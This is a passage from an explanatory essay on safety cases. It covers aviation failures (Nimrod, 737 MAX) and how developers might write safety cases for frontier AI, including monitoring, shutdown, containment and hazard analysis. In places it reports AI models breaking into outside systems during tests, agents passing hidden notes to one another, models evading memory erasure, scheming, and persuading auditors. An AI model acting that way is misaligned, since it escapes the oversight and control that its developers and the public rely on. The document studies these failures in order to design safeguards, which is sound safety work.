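Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house, make them much shorter and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming safety. (Clymer and colleagues later used the same term for a document that argues against the developer's case.) In a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

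### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amended version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) links this pressure to efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

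The new aircraft had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

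Boeing expected pilots to recognise a malfunction and correct it, and federal guidance assumes that they do so within four seconds. If engineers assume that a pilot can correct a fault in time, they rate it as less severe, and safeguards such as a second sensor may not be required. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption, because one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this, and had no legal duty to do so. It also left most airline pilots unaware that MCAS existed.

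A crew that understood the fault could save the aircraft. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do. The captain did not record the remedy in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it.

The assumption became more dangerous in 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS to flight at lower speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down, by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect such changes. The more powerful version of MCAS therefore relied on a safety analysis written for a weaker one.

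Boeing's own staff did part of the checking. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to assess designs on its behalf. In 2013 one of these representatives agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, the two problems central to both crashes. The representative did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

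The FAA didn't require a British-style safety case for the 737 MAX. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If so, a bad assumption also got through a mainly prescriptive system, and the Nimrod's failure can't be blamed only on the use of safety cases.

### Warning signs

Some of what went wrong with the Nimrod was visible before anyone died, since an outsider could have counted its open hazards in an afternoon. A reviewer with only a few days might reasonably start with that count, but also has to read the reasons given for closing the most serious hazards. A log with no open hazards proves little, because the project team closed hazard H73 by calling it tolerable. In his speech, Haddon-Cave cited a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, about diagrams in which a box contains the claim that all hazards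 are acceptably mitigated and a reference to a much less tidy log.

Reviewers will find it harder to tell whether the authors assumed their conclusion from the start. Haddon-Cave recommended examining the top claim. If the authors set out to show that "the system is safe", they tend to use every box beneath it to support that claim, whereas claiming that "the risks are controlled" lets them list risks that are not. A reviewer could also ask what changed because of the safety case. If four years of analysis led to no new part, restriction or further test, the authors may have been looking only for confirmation.

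Another sign is that nobody uses the document. Crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base did not help write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Witnesses had described similar problems to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A railway inspector said that employing consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave thought some writers padded military safety cases to justify an invoice and to give them a "thud factor".

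Stale assumptions are the hardest sign of a weakened safety case to spot, because an outdated assumption looks the same on the page as a current one. Many military safety cases described old aircraft as originally designed and ignored decades of wear. A reviewer can find the mismatch only by comparing each important assumption with the present design, which requires a record of which version of the design each assumption was based on. For the 737 MAX, that comparison would have shown that Boeing had analysed pilots' reactions to a weaker version of MCAS than the one it installed.

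These signs come from systems that failed, and nobody seems to have counted how often they appear in the safety cases of systems that did not. Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military safety cases generally, and most of those aircraft did not explode. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, similarly argued that a system can operate safely even when its safety argument has many gaps. The signs therefore show that a decision-maker should not rely on the document, but they are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the system is.

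### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the problem goes beyond misuse. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. In her view, they should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems she identified closely match those Haddon-Cave found.

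Leveson also worried that a regulator who starts from the developer's argument may adopt the developer's view of the system and stop acting as an opponent. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld challenged this in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an earlier discussion on the mailing list. He asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf did not suffer badly from this bias if it was such a big problem.

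The 737 MAX has made civil aviation certification a less reassuring alternative to safety cases. Boeing's representatives kept doubts about MCAS from the FAA, although loyalty or fear for their careers could explain this as well as bias could. The failure happened under one of the other forms of certification that Leveson prefers, so it doesn't support her preference. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew of companies that submitted the same evidence about the same equipment to safety-case assessors and to civil aviation authorities, and saw no systematic bias among the safety-case assessors. This is one engineer's experience, but assessors' habits may well matter more than the document's format.

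Safety-case researchers have conceded part of the criticism of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that research had shown it to be "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a safety case free of this bias.

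Rushby's remedy is a systematic search for defeaters, which is close to what Leveson wants and can be part of a safety case. But the search is easy to cut when time runs out, because the author can finish the document without it and nobody can say in advance what the search would have found.

### How strong is the evidence that safety cases work?

Neither side can settle the argument with accident statistics. Offshore accidents in British waters fell after Piper Alpha, but the industry made many other changes while it was adopting safety cases, and no comparable group of platforms operated without them. Habli and colleagues point out that it is also unknown whether most other safety activities are effective.

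Rare disasters make it especially hard to tell whether a safety rule has worked. Suppose an industry has a major accident once every ten years on average, and a new rule halves the rate. If accidents occur independently, the chance of a decade without one rises from *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 37 per cent, to *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61 per cent. An accident-free decade is therefore only weak evidence that the rule worked, because more than a third of decades would be accident-free without the rule. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" has the same flaw, because a fire that happens once in 30 years on average has a 37 per cent chance of not happening in any given 30 years.

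Researchers might instead test whether safety cases improve judgement, for example by planting a hazard in a design and seeing whether reviewers find it more often with a safety case than without. Such direct evidence also seems scarce. Some researchers propose calculating how much confidence an argument deserves, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of their methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds that little was known even about what safety experts thought of the benefits and difficulties of safety cases.

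The argument for safety cases therefore rests mainly on reasoning and professional experience. Writing down an argument plausibly exposes its gaps, and accident inquiries have repeatedly found gaps that a careful reader could have seen. But the Nimrod had a safety case, and nobody read it carefully. An AI company that adopts safety cases can't cite a measured reduction in risk to justify the time they take.

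### Too slow or too fast

Other critics complain that safety regulation takes too long and costs too much. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government had set up under the economist John Fingleton, concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power. It partly blamed overlapping regulators and a cautious culture that put process above results. It also criticised how regulators and companies applied the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. Its 47 recommendations included a single commission to lead nuclear regulation.

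The complaint about caution is plausible, because operators have no formula for deciding when the cost of a measure has become grossly disproportionate to its safety benefit. An engineer who stops too early may be blamed after an accident, while the project pays for one more analysis. Each extra study can seem sensible, even if the studies together delay a plant by years without making it noticeably safer.

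In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, and Sofia Guerra argued that governments were using AI companies' demand for electricity to justify weaker nuclear rules and faster licensing. In May 2025, for instance, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Khlaaf and Guerra see licensing as the work by which engineers discover whether a design is safe, and producing the documents faster, with AI or otherwise, does not speed up that discovery.

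The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Fingleton's taskforce mainly objected to work that adds little safety, such as satisfying several regulators on the same point, while Khlaaf and Guerra objected to losing the analysis itself. A fixed deadline puts pressure on both kinds of work. A company may well drop the search for new hazards before it drops a form that the regulator requires, because an inspector will notice a missing form. The Nimrod's safety case suffered from both problems. It took years to prepare and produced a large volume of paper, and the people who approved it did not read the part about the duct.

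## Setting the scope: which decision, which stage, which hazards

Whoever writes a safety case first has to settle which decision it supports, which system it covers, how people will use that system and which harms count. The answers were obvious for the pressure cooker. The maker was deciding whether to sell a vessel and its valve to households, and the harm was a burst. For a frontier model, the company has to choose each answer, and a wrong choice can leave it with a good argument about something other than what it is about to do.

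### The decision, the system, the setting and the harms

A useful description of the decision specifies an action that someone can still refuse, such as giving 500 employees access to a particular checkpoint next Monday. The question "Is the model safe?" is too vague because it has no date and the answer depends on what people do with the model afterwards.

The system may be the model alone, the model with tools, or the model with both tools and safeguards. Tools let a model search the web or run code, while safeguards include filters, monitoring software and human reviewers. Evidence about one combination may not apply to another. If a filter blocks requests for help with hacking, tests of the filtered model reveal little about an unfiltered copy. Better tools can also make a model more capable without further training. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which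 sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower limit on what a model can do.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, draws the boundary much more widely. The example is a language model that runs research experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's secret code. The system is the whole company, including the employees who use the model, a weaker model that monitors it, a human auditor and the team that can shut it down. Only the internet is outside the system. A boundary this wide takes longer to analyse, but it lets Mylius find faults in how people manage the model as well as in the software.

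The setting includes who uses the system, for what and for how long. An internal research assistant and a public chatbot may use the same model but still need different safety arguments, because employees have access to secret code, while anonymous customers may be hostile.

Authors usually consider only harms above a certain severity. Clymer and colleagues considered catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. OpenAI's framework has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over a model. An accident that killed 100 people would therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but might not meet Clymer and colleagues' threshold.

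These thresholds work less well for hazards, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They ask whether a slightly wrong goal that a model learned in training becomes a hazard only once someone can foresee billions of dollars in damage, and who would decide. The same goal might cause a trivial error in one task and a disaster in another. It seems better to use severity to choose which losses to prevent, and then to record any condition that could lead to them, including conditions that have so far done little damage.

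The choice of harms also affects when a safety case can be made. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. A release case that covered these campaigns would need an argument that monitoring will find them and that staff will respond in time.

### Four points at which to require a case

A company or regulator could require a safety case before an RL run, before internal deployment, before release or at fixed intervals.

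| Point | What the case can catch | What it is likely to miss | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an RL run | Faulty rewards and weak containment | Skills the model has yet to learn | Holds up training, possibly several times per model |
| Before internal deployment | Leaks, sabotage and attacks on outsiders by a model that staff are using | Misuse by the public; failures that appear only in long use | Keeps a new tool from staff, including safety researchers |
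| Before release | Misuse by customers and weak public safeguards | Harm during training or internal use | Postpones sales while competitors continue |
| At fixed intervals | Gradual changes in the model, its tools or its users | A sudden change between two reviews | Little, if work continues during the review |

During an RL run, a model already runs code and uses tools to complete its practice tasks. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had considered frontier RL runs and internal deployments to be its highest-risk work. A safety case written before the run can examine the tasks, the rewards and the barriers around the model. But the model will be more capable at the end of the run than when it was last tested, so the author has to either show that the barriers would hold against a stronger model or set points at which training stops for new tests.

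How much delay this causes is uncertain, but OpenAI's experience with stricter safeguards gives some idea. After the company raised its security requirements for its Astra models, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which shows that a rule meant to make training safer can also hold up safety research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

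By the time a model is deployed internally, the developer can test the skills it has learned. The users are few and identifiable, and the company can withdraw access within minutes. Delaying deployment mostly means losing productivity. That loss may be large where the model would have helped build its successor, which gives research managers a strong reason to want it early.

The evidence is usually best just before release, since the developer has a finished model, its final safeguards and some record of internal use. Release also exposes the system to many more people, some of them hostile, and if the developer publishes the parameters, it can't take them back. But a safety case begun just before release is too late to prevent the model from escaping during training, and the pressure to approve is greatest then because everything else is ready.

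Developers can set fixed review intervals by the calendar or by the amount of training. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes an early version of OpenAI's policy, in which the company promised to evaluate its models at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods). A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 10), so OpenAI would test the model at least three times along the way.

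The interval between tests matters because a new skill can appear over a small increase in compute. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It also raises the possibility that the risk could change over a threefold increase or less. Testing at every doubling would place at least one test within any threefold increase, but if tests came only at every fourfold increase, the whole change could happen between two of them.

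Calendar intervals are simpler but have the same weakness. At METR's latest doubling time, a model family's time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly reviews. But reviews triggered only by training would miss cases where staff connect a new tool to an existing model.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), company policies already typically included plans for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. These evaluations supply evidence, but someone still has to argue that the evidence is enough for the next step.

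A developer with few specialists probably shouldn't write four separate cases. The description of the barriers, the monitoring and the people who can stop the model will be much the same for an RL run and for internal deployment. The developer could write that part before the first run, add test results before employees get access, and add the argument about hostile customers before release. This would also leave less to write in the last few weeks, when an author is most likely to skip steps.

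### Models in use before release

Internal deployment is easy to leave out of a safety case because many policies developed around product releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model might evade human oversight. A promise in this legal document may therefore not cover a model that only employees use. OpenAI may still do more in practice, because its separate Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires.

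In *Fortune*, Gioino (2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*) reported on a briefing by Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Chan said that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and the companies had not always put internal safeguards in place. He thought this may have contributed to recent incidents but did not name one.

The incidents show that a safeguard can be missing from the use that causes harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in which the company had deliberately left its safeguards off. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing, without the monitoring the company uses on public versions. Testers can have a good reason to switch safeguards off, because refusals would hide what a model is capable of. But the test then uses a more dangerous system than the public product, so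 it needs its own argument that the model can't reach anyone outside.

Testing before internal deployment will not find every problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to work on long tasks. Limited use by employees revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. This is a good reason to start with a small group and to state in the safety case which observations would make a developer withdraw access.

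OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards separately for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These measures could support a safety case for internal work, but an argument that they are enough would still have to address a model that does its damage in less than 35 seconds or without being detected.

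### The criticism that AI safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed only part of the established method. They argue that most AI safety cases justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that testers have found nothing seriously wrong with it. In other industries, the argument starts with the decisions engineers made during design.

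They compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to use because its designers made choices throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. Testing what a bird strike does to the blades is one step in the argument that the engine is safe. No regulator would accept a new aircraft merely because it had not crashed in tests.

The equivalent choices in AI would begin before training. A developer might remove information about dangerous weapons from the pretraining data, or change the later training to limit what the model learns about them. It might also decide against a new type of model that performs better but whose reasoning people can't read. If the developer starts its safety case just before release, it has already made these choices and can only defend them.

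In one example from Feakins and colleagues, the developer can't eliminate a hazard because the pretraining data is too large to remove everything relevant to weapons. The developer instead trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, to discourage harmful ones. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before answering. Training on people's ratings can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and a named person at the company has to decide whether to accept that side effect. At each step, the safety case records what the developer did and what risk remained.

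The criticism matters because researchers often cite other industries' use of safety cases as a reason to recommend them for AI. That is no longer a good reason if AI developers drop the methods that made safety cases useful in those industries. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate safety cases for different stages of a model's life, such as one for pretraining alone, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

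Part of this criticism can be fairly answered. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is new. They also acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss work throughout a system's life, and that the later AISI paper by Hilton and colleagues mentions steps during development. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment but wrote that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. So the disagreement is mostly about how much attention the earlier stages have received.

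A harder problem is that AI developers often can't say what effect a design decision will have until they have trained and tested the model. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming, meaning hidden pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. This is a good example of evidence about a design decision, but it comes from testing a trained model. For now, an AI safety case that starts early will probably depend more on final tests than an aircraft's does. Its early parts are likely to be strongest on matters engineers understand, such as which networks the model can reach during training.

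### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines start the work before RL training. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and asks for structured documentation in the meantime. The fullest description is *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The documentation has to explain how the developer will prevent training from producing bad behaviour. People and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents look for faulty tasks on which a model could score highly without doing the intended work. Researchers also adjust the automatic graders and track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently as a result.

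The safety case then has to describe the containment and the monitoring. Containment includes the sandbox (a closed environment in which the model works) and the research computers that run it. Red teams keep attacking both to find weaknesses. The company keeps tamper-proof records of the agents' actions so that investigators can later work out what happened. The monitoring should catch nearly all behaviour of the kinds already known to be dangerous, which presumably means accepting some false alarms.

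Another member of staff writes a dissent, looking for holes in the documentation and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to reply. This resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. OpenAI's version seems more promising than a second free-standing document, because the dissenter challenges particular steps and the training team can't ignore the challenge. It also gives someone the job of looking for defeaters.

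The documentation then goes to senior reviewers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping an unsafe run, the chance of at least one veto would be 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66 per cent. Real reviewers are less independent, since they work for the same company, read the same document and know the consequences of a delay. The senior research managers responsible for a run may also be among its reviewers. OpenAI tries to counter this by holding those managers accountable for the safety documentation and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

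If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training run pauses automatically. OpenAI's earlier rule, which Help Net Security described in August, relied more on staff, who were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary was false. The automatic pause helps when staff miss an alert because it arrives at night or gets lost among others. It doesn't help when someone acknowledges the alert and lets the run continue, so the two rules work best together.

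The company should also have a plan to pause every relevant run if someone finds a problem that might invalidate the documentation, such as a new security flaw. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI's internal oversight bodies can read the documents. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with selected changes, and the company publishes its conclusions once the investigation ends. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace what else a misaligned model contributed to. If it had written training data for another model, or graded that model's answers, the fault might have spread.

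These guidelines answer some of the York researchers' criticism, because they deal with rewards, data and containment while the developer can still change them. But they start at RL, so they require no document before decisions about the pretraining data. OpenAI also wrote them for itself and was still putting them into practice when it published them. A veto is of little use to a reviewer who gets the document the night before an expensive run begins, so how well the system works will depend partly on how early the authors start writing.

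### Finding the hazards

Once the scope is clear, the author needs a list of hazards. According to Mylius, AI companies' safety policies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Experts may think of the most alarming hazards and overlook a mundane one, such as a shutdown order that arrives an hour late.

Mylius proposes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines give commands that should keep the system within safe limits, and the analyst looks for ways each command could go wrong, even if every component works as designed. Mylius applies the method's four stages to the research assistant that might leak secret code.

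The analyst first lists losses, meaning outcomes that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius lists six losses, all to the AI company, and concentrates on theft of its intellectual property. The corresponding hazard is that the model sends sensitive data to outsiders. Reversing the hazard gives the safety requirement that the model must not send such data. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include losses to others, such as damage to national security. A safety case meant to protect the public would need to include them.

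The second stage is a diagram of who can command whom and what information comes back. The safety team can shut the model down. The software that passes tasks to the model can erase the model's memory between tasks or ask a human auditor to check suspicious work.

In the third stage, the analyst asks whether each command could cause a hazard if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. For the shutdown command, this produces four possibilities:

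- The team does not shut the model down while it is leaking data.
- The team shuts it down when there has been no leak.
- The team shuts it down too late.
- The team keeps it shut down long after solving the problem.

The second and fourth would mainly delay the company's work. The late shutdown could allow a theft, so Mylius takes it to the final stage and asks why it might happen. In the scenario, the safety team detects an attempt to leak data but lets the model finish an urgent project under closer monitoring. The team wrongly believes the monitoring is enough, and lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. The leak succeeds even though the alarm worked. One remedy would be to let the employee on duty stop the model without asking anyone. OpenAI's automatic pause deals with a related problem, in which nobody responds to the alarm.

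The same questions also reveal technical faults. The command to erase the model's memory might fail because of a bug, and nobody would know unless something checked the result. Or the command might work, but the model could already have hidden notes for itself in ordinary files. This somewhat resembles what Gioino reports happened before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months.

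The example shows that STPA can find plausible problems, including organisational ones that a list of dangerous skills would miss. It doesn't show that STPA finds more than a good workshop would, because Mylius did not compare the two. The analysis describes an imaginary company and starts from a published safety case sketch that was not meant to be complete. It covers only the period when the model is in use, although analysts can apply STPA during design, where Feakins and colleagues would want it to begin.

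### A shorter analysis for a small team

Mylius responds to STPA's reputation for being slow by citing a trial at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This was a modest effort for Google, but five months is longer than the time between many frontier model releases.

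Mylius suggests that an AI company give one or two people a single threat to analyse. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. The analysts would interview the people who know the system, draw the diagram, and compare their findings with the hazards already on the company's list. The company would record how long the work took and decide whether the new findings justified it.

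Most of the time saved comes from choosing one loss or hazard and following only the unsafe commands that lead to it. The analysts still need the whole diagram, because they can't tell in advance which command matters. Mylius's example has at least 24 commands, which makes about 100 questions. At ten minutes each, a pair of analysts could answer them in a little over two working days, though drawing an accurate diagram would take longer. They would then work out detailed scenarios only for the worst answers.

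The analysis should cover the people as well as the software, even when time is short. Leaving them out would exclude the late shutdown, which is the sort of problem the method is good at finding. The analysts should also look beyond the failures the company already expects, since the purpose is to find others.

Postponed hazards should go into a hazard log, a running list that engineers use to track unresolved hazards. Each entry needs an owner and a deadline for returning to it, set by a decision such as whether to start internal deployment. Without both, a log can fill up with open hazards, as the Nimrod's did.

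A small team can also shorten the argument by removing a hazard, which safety engineers try to do before reducing the risk. If a model has no route to the internet during training, the team doesn't have to predict how it would use one. The team still has to show that there is no route, but a security engineer can check the cables and software permissions without understanding the model.

Much of the diagram will still be useful for the next model, because teams, monitoring software and shutdown procedures usually change more slowly than models do. But the analysts must recheck their assumptions about the model's abilities. In Mylius's example, the human auditor is a safeguard only as long as the model can't persuade the auditor to approve malicious code. The next model may be able to do so, even if the auditor, the procedure and the diagram haven't changed.

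## Choosing an argument that can be finished before the decision

Once the author of a safety case has a scope and a list of hazards, they must choose how to argue that those hazards are acceptable. Clymer and colleagues list four types of argument in the order they expect developers to rely on them. An inability argument is that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm, even with no restrictions on it. A safeguards argument, which they call a control argument, is that a capable model and its users can't get past the protections. An alignment argument is that the model could cause harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends. The last type relies on the judgment of trusted AI advisers that other systems are safe, and would matter mainly once those systems are too complex for people to judge.

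Developers also use a comparative argument, that a new model adds little risk beyond models already in use. This argument is the quickest to finish. The times in this table are rough estimates for a small team whose testing software already works.

| Argument | Time to complete | Main evidence | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Days | Scores for the old and new models on the same tests, and a sound case for the old one | The new model is clearly more capable, or nobody showed that the old one was safe |
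| Inability | Days to weeks if the tests exist, otherwise months | Poor results on tasks that stand in for the harm | The model passes the tests |
| Safeguards | Days to weeks to test finished safeguards, months to build them | Failed attacks by skilled people | Someone finds a reliable way round them or steals the model's parameters |
| Alignment | Months, and a strong version probably needs new research | Good behaviour in many settings, and reasons to think it is not a pretence | The model meets situations unlike the tests, or an incident casts doubt on them |

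Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. A developer in a hurry is likely to favour arguments that are ready now, and these tend to stop working as models improve.

### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out a full inability argument about cyberattacks. They work at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument. Shortened a little, their tree looks like this:

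- Claim: releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattack.
    - Argument: every attack is either a new type or a known type.
        - Subclaim: the risk from new types is acceptable.
            - Evidence: monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline.
        - Subclaim: the risk from known types is acceptable.
            - Argument: a model that can't help with the easiest harmful attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.
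                - Subclaim: the model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
                    - Argument: two sets of practice tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, stand in for the real work.
                        - Subclaim: the tasks and their pass marks are a fair substitute.
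                            - Evidence: trials with people of known skill, and expert opinion.
                        - Subclaim: the model scores below the apprentice's mark on both sets.
                            - Evidence: the test results.
                        - Subclaim: the testers got the best performance the model is capable of.
                            - Evidence: records of their attempts, including extra training on similar tasks.

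The practice tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark them immediately by checking whether the solver has found the string.

Much of the time saved comes from the argument about easy attacks, which lets the team test only the combinations of attacker, method and target that need the least skill. The argument assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for a model, so the team should check a few harder attacks as well.

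Goemans and colleagues list defeaters throughout the argument tree. For example, testers under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly on. Some attack methods are state secrets, so the team may not know them. A government might also train the model further on a private collection of software flaws and get better results than the testers did. One remedy is to set the capability threshold low, so that the model can improve somewhat after release without becoming dangerous.

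The template has no timetable, so the next table estimates which arguments a team of about five could support if they already had the tasks and the software to run them.

| Part of the argument | After ten days | After ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| New types of attack | The existing monitoring and emergency plan, checked against the new release | A rehearsed shutdown, and arrangements to exchange warnings with outside bodies |
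| Choice of attacks | One or two attacks from published research | A longer list, reviewed by a national cybersecurity agency |
| Tasks and pass marks | Existing tasks, with experts' guesses at how an apprentice would score | Scores from volunteers at both skill levels, working with only a search engine |
| The model's score | Automated results | Automated results and a trial in which non-experts work with the model |
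| Best performance | A few rounds of improved instructions and tools | Extra training on similar tasks until the gains tail off, and an outside check of the records |

After ten days, the team could support the narrow claim that, with the tools they tried, the model scored below what experts guessed an apprentice would score. That might justify a limited release if the model failed nearly every task. If the model scored close to the experts' guess, the result would settle very little, because the guess could easily be off by more than the difference. After ten weeks, the team could defend the subclaim about non-experts and apprentices, although volunteers in a study don't have the motives or patience of real attackers.

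More time doesn't help with every part of a safety case. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, the plan for taking the model offline fails however well the team rehearses it. Goemans and colleagues therefore want more foresight about possible attacks in the safety case for an open model.

They also note that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest adding probabilities. Suppose the conclusion depends on all five parts in the table, the team is 95 per cent sure of each, and mistakes in one are unrelated to mistakes in another. The team can then be only about 77 per cent (0.95<sup>5</sup>) sure that the whole argument holds. A reviewer who finds each of the five parts convincing may well be more confident than that.

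### When a model outgrows the argument

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarises the company's tests of each Claude model, shows how quickly an inability argument can stop holding. In November 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 had no cyber skills that posed a catastrophic risk. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with no human help after the first instruction. A safety case that relied on weak hacking skills would have needed a different argument within five months.

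The argument can also weaken before the model becomes dangerous, because the tests are too easy. Anthropic used automated tests to show that its models couldn't do the work of a junior AI researcher. Opus 4.6 reached the top score on most of them, so they could no longer show this. Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior colleague within three months. In similar surveys, none of seven respondents had thought so for Sonnet 4.5, and none of 18 for Opus 4.5. A survey takes a few days, but it replaces a measurement with the opinions of people whose employer wants to release the model.

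Harder tests can restore the argument for a while. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on real engineering problems that its staff had solved. The model scored 55.8 per cent, and the company thinks a model able to substitute for its researchers would score about 85 per cent. Unlike the survey, this test shows a visible gap, and outsiders can ask how fast the score is rising.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

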